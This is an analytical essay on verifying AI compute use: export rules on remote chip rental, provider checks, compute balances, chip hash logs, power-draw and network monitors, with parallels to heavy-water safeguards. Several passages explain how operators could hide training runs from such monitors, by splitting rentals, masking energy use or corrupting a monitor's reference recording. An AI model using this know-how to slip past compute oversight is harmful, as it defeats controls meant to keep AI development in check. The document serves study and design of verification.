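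The provider then adds up the chips rented by the customer and its affiliates and compares the total with the threshold. This is the easiest check because the provider allocates the chips and bills for them. The total can itself be a warning, as Rohstoff-Einfuhr's order of heavy water should have been. If a small software firm suddenly rents 5,000 chips, the provider should ask what they are for, as Norsk Hydro asked I.G. Farben in 1940 why it wanted heavy water.

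A cloud customer's stated purpose is hard to check. Under BIS's 2025 guidance, a chip buyer certifies that it will not pass the chips on for military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud provider can ask its customers for a similar statement about use, but it can check the statement against little more than the customer's business and the number of chips rented. The exemption for recommender systems makes the problem worse, because an online retailer could rent thousands of chips to recommend products and later use some of them to train a general-purpose model. The data centre's owner or operator would then need a licence, but might not notice the change.

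For this reason the checks have to continue after the contract begins, as customers change owners, rent more chips and start new projects. BIS has some experience with regular reporting through a programme it created in 2024, under which data centres with advance approval could receive chips without individual licences. These data centres had to file reports twice a year that included an inventory of the controlled items, the dates they arrived and who received them (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). But six months is a long interval for rented compute, because ten thousand chips could finish the training run in the earlier example ten times between reports. A provider can check the total every day through its own billing system.

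### What a provider can see

Cloud providers collect much of the necessary information anyway, to bill their customers and keep their networks running.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Who signed the contract, who logs in and roughly from where | Whether the customer is working for someone else |
| Payments | Who pays, and how much | Where the payer got the money |
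| Chip-hours | How many chips the customer uses, for how long and how heavily | What the chips are calculating |
| Network traffic | How much data moves between chips and to the outside, and when | What the data contain |

Auditors can check payments and chip-hours against each other. In November 2026, renting one B300, a recent Nvidia chip, cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. Renting a thousand of them for 30 days would use 720,000 chip-hours and cost about $5.2 million. If a provider reported only a tenth of those hours, an auditor with access to its bank statements could notice the difference. Norway could also compare heavy-water shipments with payments, but neither record changed when the CEA moved water from one reactor to another.

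A cloud provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one for users from patterns of chip use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips work almost without pause for weeks and constantly exchange results with each other, while little data leaves the building. A model that answers users' requests usually runs on many smaller groups of chips and exchanges short messages with the outside, more by day than by night. These patterns are not conclusive, since a customer can do both kinds of work at once or deliberately disguise one as the other.

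Neither pattern reveals what a model is for. To find out, a provider would have to read the customer's programs, data or finished parameters, and might still need an expert to judge them. Contracts generally forbid this. Some newer AI chips also keep a customer's data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, so the provider's staff cannot read it. In 1968, the usage records of the CEA's civilian computers would not have revealed what the calculations were for either.

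### Affiliates and multiple providers

A buyer who wants more compute than the rule allows can hide its identity or divide what it rents. It can hide by renting through an affiliate, a business partner or a reseller whose paperwork does not mention it. The provider is still responsible if it is aware of a high probability that the real user is Chinese. But the provider may honestly miss a connection that runs through several holding companies, and it earns more if it does not look very hard. Some intermediaries may also deliberately help with evasion, as American officials suspect Megaspeed of doing.

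Dividing the work may not even break the rule. A Chinese company could openly rent 700 H200s from each of five unrelated providers. Each data centre would supply about 11 million TPP, which is under the threshold, and the sites would not count as linked under the rule. The company would have 3,500 chips in all, more than four times the number that would require a licence at a single site. Soviet heavy-water exporters faced the same tactic in the 1980s.

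Compute is harder to combine than heavy water. During training, chips must repeatedly merge their changes to the model's parameters, and connections between data centres are far slower than those inside one. Developers can merge the changes less often, but this loses some efficiency. Five separate groups of 700 chips are therefore worse than a single group of 3,500 for one large training run, but just as good for work that divides easily, such as answering users, testing many small models or producing text to train a larger model elsewhere.

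Each of the five providers would see a modest customer within the limit. Only someone with all five providers' records and reliable information about who owned the customers could find the total. Similarly, the French heavy-water surplus appeared only when Milhollin added Norway's sales to those of the United States. Providers compete with each other and have good reasons not to exchange customer lists, so a regulator would have to collect the figures. Requiring every provider to report large rentals by ultimate owner would make splitting rentals among providers much less useful, though it would not help against an owner who stayed hidden.

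### Cutting off access

A cloud provider can withdraw computing power just by disabling a customer's account, which stops the customer's programs. It does not need the customer's agreement, and it does not have to send inspectors or ship anything home. Norway, by contrast, had a written right to end its 1959 sale of heavy water to Israel but needed Israel's agreement to get any of the water back.

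However, the provider holds this power, not the American government. If a Malaysian company owns the data centre, officials in Washington can only threaten the company's future supply of chips or press the Malaysian government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The pressure may already be working, as The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to alert its data centres to companies on American blacklists. Such pressure also strains relations with friendly governments, which was one reason the United States never pressed France over heavy water.

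In the 90 days before the February deadline, customers could also use 10,000 chips to complete the earlier training run five times. A short notice period would be harsh on providers with signed contracts, and BIS may have thought sudden cancellations would do more damage than a few extra training runs. But advance warning gives up part of the main advantage of rented compute.

Cutting off access also does not recover what the customer has already made. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters. At two bytes each they fill 1.5 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy that in

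1.5 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,200 seconds,

or 20 minutes. Developers also save copies during training in case a machine fails. A customer who loses access halfway through can therefore take the latest copy to another provider and continue from there. Moonshot has published the parameters of Kimi models for anyone to download, and no provider can call those back.

Heavy water stayed with the buyer for decades, but the plutonium made with it was a physical material that inspectors could weigh and the buyer could not duplicate. A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps its chips but easily loses control of the model trained on them. Cutting off access is therefore most valuable before or during a training run. Afterwards, it can still make the model more expensive to offer to millions of users, because answering them also takes many chips, but a military customer with a few hundred users might need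 only a small cluster of its own.

The United States also briefly tried to control the trained models that computing power produces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, placed export controls on the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud providers were to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it trained, and to apply for a licence if necessary. This control ended with the rest of the rule. Providers would have struggled to enforce it anyway, because they cannot tell an encrypted model from any other large file. The only remaining control is the condition on parameters in the January 2026 licences for chips sold to China.

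### Privacy and competition

Customers have good reason to dislike these checks, because companies put medical records, unpublished research and trade secrets on rented machines and may fear that a provider looking for forbidden uses will read them. Most of the checks do not require reading customers' data, since ownership papers, invoices and chip-hours are business records, and the threshold depends on the number of chips and the customer's nationality. The fear is more justified for the checks on purpose, because records of use are weak evidence of purpose and a nervous provider might want to inspect the data itself. A rule could limit this danger by stating that providers need not inspect content and are responsible only for what their ordinary records show.

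Foreign customers may also object to American officials learning who rents from a data centre in Singapore or Brazil. A provider that hands over names could break local privacy law or expose a client's plans to a competitor. Reporting only rentals above a high threshold would spare nearly all customers, because few companies use 760 H200s at once. For the rest, privacy conflicts with oversight, because a regulator cannot add up a company's rentals from several providers without knowing its name.

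The objection about competition is that customers will leave for providers who ask fewer questions, as some buyers of heavy water apparently chose Norway over the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the rule had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December. Some of that business may only be delayed, because providers can still apply for licences. Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and the rent of a B300 fell by 7% in November. One month's price is weak evidence of the rule's effect, but one would expect such a drop if large customers were leaving.

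The comparison with Norway has limits. American conditions on heavy water covered only American supplies, so a buyer could avoid them by going to Norsk Hydro. The November rule covers American chips in any foreign data centre, so a Chinese company gains nothing by moving from an American provider in Malaysia to a Japanese one in Osaka. It would have to find a provider with other chips, currently mostly Huawei's, which are in short supply. If Chinese factories catch up, the rule will lose this advantage and mainly drive customers away.

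Non-American providers have a stronger complaint. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to import advanced chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American-owned competitor nearby only has to make sure its supplier reports the sale. The difference has some justification, because American officials can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But the rule also shifts business to American cloud companies, and a foreign government that sees it as protectionism will be less willing to help enforce it.

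The Semiconductor Industry Association objected more broadly that the AI Diffusion Rule imposed worldwide licensing and quotas on mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA 2025). The controls on remote access avoid most of this, since they have a threshold, apply to customers from particular countries and exempt one common commercial use. However, they require providers to know much more about their customers than a simple quota would.

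## Comparing AI compute with its declared use

A regulator with access to every provider's records could try the French calculation on AI compute by estimating how much work an operator's chips could have done and subtracting the work the operator declared. With AI compute, however, the remainder can be too uncertain to reveal even a large secret training run.

### An illustrative balance

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real site. A data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the most that the chips could do in a year is

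20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Real chips achieve much less than the ceiling because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and stand idle during repairs and between jobs. Utilisation is the share of the ceiling they achieve. At 30% utilisation the site delivers 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the year, and at 50% it delivers 3.2 × 10²⁶, a difference of about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

The operator could secretly train a model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by running a tenth of the chips for a year at 40% utilisation. The difference between the low and high estimates is large enough for five such runs, so an outsider who knows only the number of chips can't tell a secret run from a well-managed data centre. To detect one run, the outsider would have to know the average utilisation to within a range of about four percentage points. The operator's own records could provide that figure, but the regulator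 would then be relying on the party it wants to check.

The French surplus was much easier to detect than the secret run. By Milhollin's figures, the surplus was about as large as the whole civilian need, whereas the secret run is a tenth of the site's work. The French total was also known more precisely. Uncertainty about Norway's deliveries changes total French imports by about 9% either way from the midpoint, while uncertainty about utilisation changes the compute total by 25%.

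### Demand without a ceiling

Milhollin could estimate civilian need because a reactor holds a certain amount of heavy water and, once full, needs only small top-ups. Demand for compute has no similar limit, because a data centre's owner can always answer more requests, run more experiments or train a larger model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. In the paper's invented example, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for research to make its models more capable. In a second version, the company cuts that research and uses 51% to serve customers. Both versions could be entirely civilian and use the same chips. An outsider who estimated the company's compute needs from its customers alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than two.

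Chips can also change tasks faster than anyone can inspect them in person. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a chip that switched between answering requests and secret training, in bursts as short as five seconds.

### Falling compute needs

The compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

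*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability and *F* its training compute in FLOP. The number *k* is the gain from using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the training methods were the same and only the amount of compute differed. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

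e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a developer could match the secret model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 7 × 10²³ after two. The latter is about 0.1% of the illustrative site's yearly capacity. The estimate is very uncertain because the three Llama families gave quite different values of *k*, and the full range runs from no fall in required compute to a fiftyfold fall. But even a threefold yearly fall would shrink the run to a ninth of its size in two years.

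Outsiders also misjudge the training compute of announced models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such overestimates make it easier for an operator to hide secret runs. If outsiders estimate that an announced model took 10²⁶ FLOP when it took half that, the difference is enough for two of the secret runs in the example.

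According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice more credible. But a lower threshold is harder to verify. The secret run in the example is two and a half times the new threshold, and comparing total compute with declared use would still not detect it.

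### Chip logs and inspectors

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early method that does not depend on the total. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip would store a hash of the model parameters in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code that in practice only that exact data can produce. Developers would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the training record that explains each one.

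A small sample can be enough. Suppose that a rule forbids training runs above 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the operator of the 20,000 chips secretly does twice that, with the second half in a single month. Only the second half is incriminating, because the earlier copies come from a model that was still within the limit. At full speed, the second half needs about 4,800 chips, or 24% of the site. Each of them has a 95% chance of saving at least one copy that month, so about 23% of all the chips hold evidence. If inspectors check nine, the chance of finding some is

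1 − 0.77⁹ ≈ 90%.

This run was too small compared with the errors in the total for the balance to detect it. Inspectors can instead detect it by finding a single trace that has no innocent explanation, and a large run leaves thousands of such traces.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspected chips per inspector a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world already had about three-quarters of that computing capacity at the end of 2025. Smaller runs take more inspectors to find, so if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, finding models of the same ability would take about 1,400 inspectors after one year and more than 8,000 after two. Shavit accepts that the scheme suits only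 runs near the frontier.

The scheme also requires chips that owners cannot tamper with unnoticed. Shavit notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat those features on the others. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the chips for damage as well as read the logs. Chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, would also need an exemption until someone finds a reliable way to tell that work from training. An operator could put a secret training run on the exempt chips, much as the CEA could put unpledged Norwegian heavy water into the Célestins.

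Scher and Thiergart (2024) find in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods of verification are not yet feasible, but that inspectors' access to data centres can often substitute for them. This is plausible for counting chips and examining hardware, but less so for detecting work that leaves no visible sign.

### Re-running declared work

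An inspector can check a training record by repeating part of the work and comparing the results. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run. The results can differ slightly even when the record is accurate, because chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce a model's answers exactly on Nvidia hardware, without slowing down the original work. The operator has to record details such as the chip model and how many requests the chip handled together, and avoid one class of operations. A hash of one late result in the calculation then serves as a fingerprint of the steps that led to it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system for fine-tuning, the further training of an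 existing model. The provider commits to hashes of intermediate results, and the customer later chooses which steps to repeat inside a protected part of a processor.

These methods test whether declared work was what the operator said it was, but not whether the operator declared everything. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the IAEA checks both the correctness and completeness of declarations. Completeness is the harder of the two to check for AI compute, as it was for French heavy water.

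### Measuring electricity

Secret calculations use electricity, so an inspector could put a meter on the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much secret work could escape such a meter. Their method is a material balance for energy:

largest hidden work = energy that declared work could explain but did not use ÷ energy per hidden operation

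The unused energy can be large because some operations use far more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operation used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Even among operations on 16-bit numbers, energy use varied twofold, mostly because of the values the chip was multiplying. An operator can do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the inspector assume that it used high-energy ones, and use the remaining energy for secret work.

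In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the chip's time and the secret work uses 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast. The secret work can then reach

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

times the chip's entire capacity for 16-bit work. This is an upper limit that a real operator might not reach, but a schedule that the researchers constructed did hide at least 0.41 of capacity. With several additional checks, including repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the limit falls to 0.059.

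Even that would not quite be enough to detect the secret run in the illustrative data centre. If the same fraction applied there, a meter could miss up to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the secret run used. By comparison, the IAEA could measure Iran's heavy water closely enough to notice an excess of about 1%.

### Recognising training from its power pattern

A meter can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, a chip's power draw dips briefly each time it updates the model's parameters, a step that answering requests doesn't involve.

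Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around a chip's power cable and trained a program to distinguish between workloads. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chip's built-in sensors, which add no overhead but which an operator could falsify unless the hardware prevents it. Kimpson recorded only the declared work and set the monitor to flag anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre, where thousands of chips training together make the power rise and fall about once a second.

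| Test | Tried on | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, answering requests and non-AI work | 48–88% of disguised training detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training; 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy |
| Kimpson | One H200 | All 188 hidden bursts detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Misses training if the operator corrupts the reference recording |
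| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute observations missed, but at least 87% of runs detected within a day |

The disguise that was hardest for the probe and the sensors to detect was training only a small set of extra parameters, a little at a time, while the chip mostly answered requests. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the only disguise that worked would have required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result, judging by small training runs. The secret run in the example would then need between 4.8 and 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would still fit within the uncertainty of the balance. But the operator would have to give up a fifth or more of the site's normal output, and customers or staff might notice.

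One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but 20,000 chips with the same rate would produce more than 2,000 an hour. A regulator could wait until many chips raised an alarm together, as they would in a large training run, but none of the tests shows how well this would work.

The reference recording is another weak point. When the recording used to set Kimpson's alarm threshold included only 18 five-second stretches of training among 340 stretches of honest work, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra alarms, so nothing looked wrong. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

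The tests also distinguish training only from other work. A leading AI company openly trains models all the time, so the most important task there is to distinguish a secret training run from a declared one, which the tests do not do. The data-centre simulation even treated several small training runs as innocent background. Power patterns are therefore best suited to a site that has promised to do no large-scale training.

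### Network traffic and company accounts

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask the operator to repeat some of the recorded work and check that the declared model had produced it. The device would not directly stop secret training, but it would make the results harder to send out, and a secret model is of little use to an operator that cannot get it out of the data centre. Someone would also have to search the site for hidden transmitters, which the design leaves to physical security.

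Dean and Larsen propose accounts that would record how many hours each chip spent on each job. Companies would publish a summary, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Counting hours avoids the problem of utilisation, because an hour counts in full even if the chip works slowly. The secret run in the example takes about 10% of the site's chip-hours. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, which would be just accurate enough to detect the run. Nobody has tested this figure. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

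An auditor would also have to decide what each job was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, acknowledge that the boundary between research that makes models more capable and other research is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather count too much as capability research than too little, which is sensible when companies have a reason to relabel their work. A boundary between civilian and military research would be at least as fuzzy, since the same model can summarise reports for a company or an army.

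### Military use of civilian chips and models

There is good evidence that armed forces use civilian AI technology. In 2022 CSET researchers identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them. Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of Nvidia chips despite the American ban. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell their models to civilians.

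Military users may need very little compute of their own. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, to answer questions on military subjects. The model had 13 billion parameters, and they used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record held 1,000 fragments of text, one pass through them would take

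6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in under six hours. No method that compares a country's chips with its declared work could detect a job this small. Meta had done the compute-intensive part of the training openly, for civilian purposes.

Compute matters more if an armed force wants to train its own leading model or run AI systems on a large scale. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US advantage over China in AI compute, about nine to one, could supply more AI workers to the economy and, if needed, the military. This argument treats a country's civilian chips as a military reserve, which is reasonable because they are easy to reassign, but it is not evidence that any government has reassigned them.

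Substitution can happen before any such emergency. Every 10,000 imported H200s that a Chinese company puts on civilian work could free nearly 17,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a military customer. Logs and meters on the imported chips would not show this, so a regulator would also have to include the domestic chips in the balance.

However, imported chips do not free domestic ones as reliably as American heavy water freed Norwegian heavy water, because civilian demand for compute is not fixed. A Chinese company that receives 10,000 more chips may serve more customers and keep all its Huawei chips busy. To prove substitution, an investigator would need to know how the domestic chips were used before and after the imports arrived, and how they would have been used without the imports. The military purchases and models described above do not provide this information.

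### The comparison with nuclear materials

Shavit uses the IAEA as a precedent for monitoring AI training. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries use nuclear power while inspectors checked whether they kept their promises. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 benefited from nuclear power.

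The nuclear comparison works best for production. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of facilities, so a regulator can start counting them at the source. Training a leading model also takes many chips, which makes it harder to hide than most software. The IAEA checks whether a declaration is both correct and complete. This practice is useful for AI too, because a method that checks only one can miss a well-organised deception.

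The history is less encouraging than Shavit's summary. The IAEA barely tracked heavy water before the late 1970s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty never stopped France, a recognised nuclear power, from making tritium for weapons. An agency for AI would face the same problem if the countries with the most chips exempted themselves.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to use. An instrument can distinguish weapon-grade uranium from reactor fuel by measuring its enrichment. Shavit concedes that training beneficial and harmful models requires the same hardware and differs at most in code and data. Better software can also reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability, perhaps sixfold in a year, but it doesn't reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as roughly enough.

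The news about Anthropic's training compute has made some supporters of verification more doubtful. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "really bad news" for international agreements based on monitoring compute, because data centres too small for inspectors to watch may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic had described only most of its 2026 models, so its most capable ones may have used more compute. That correction is fair, but it mostly affects when the problem would arise. If compute needs keep falling, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller sites or accept that they can monitor only the newest models.

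Regulators could instead limit what a model can do, much as inspectors in the 1980s followed plutonium rather than heavy water. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would still apply if developers found ways to use less compute. But it doesn't cover later training, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Developers also calculate the loss themselves, whereas IAEA inspectors can weigh the plutonium.
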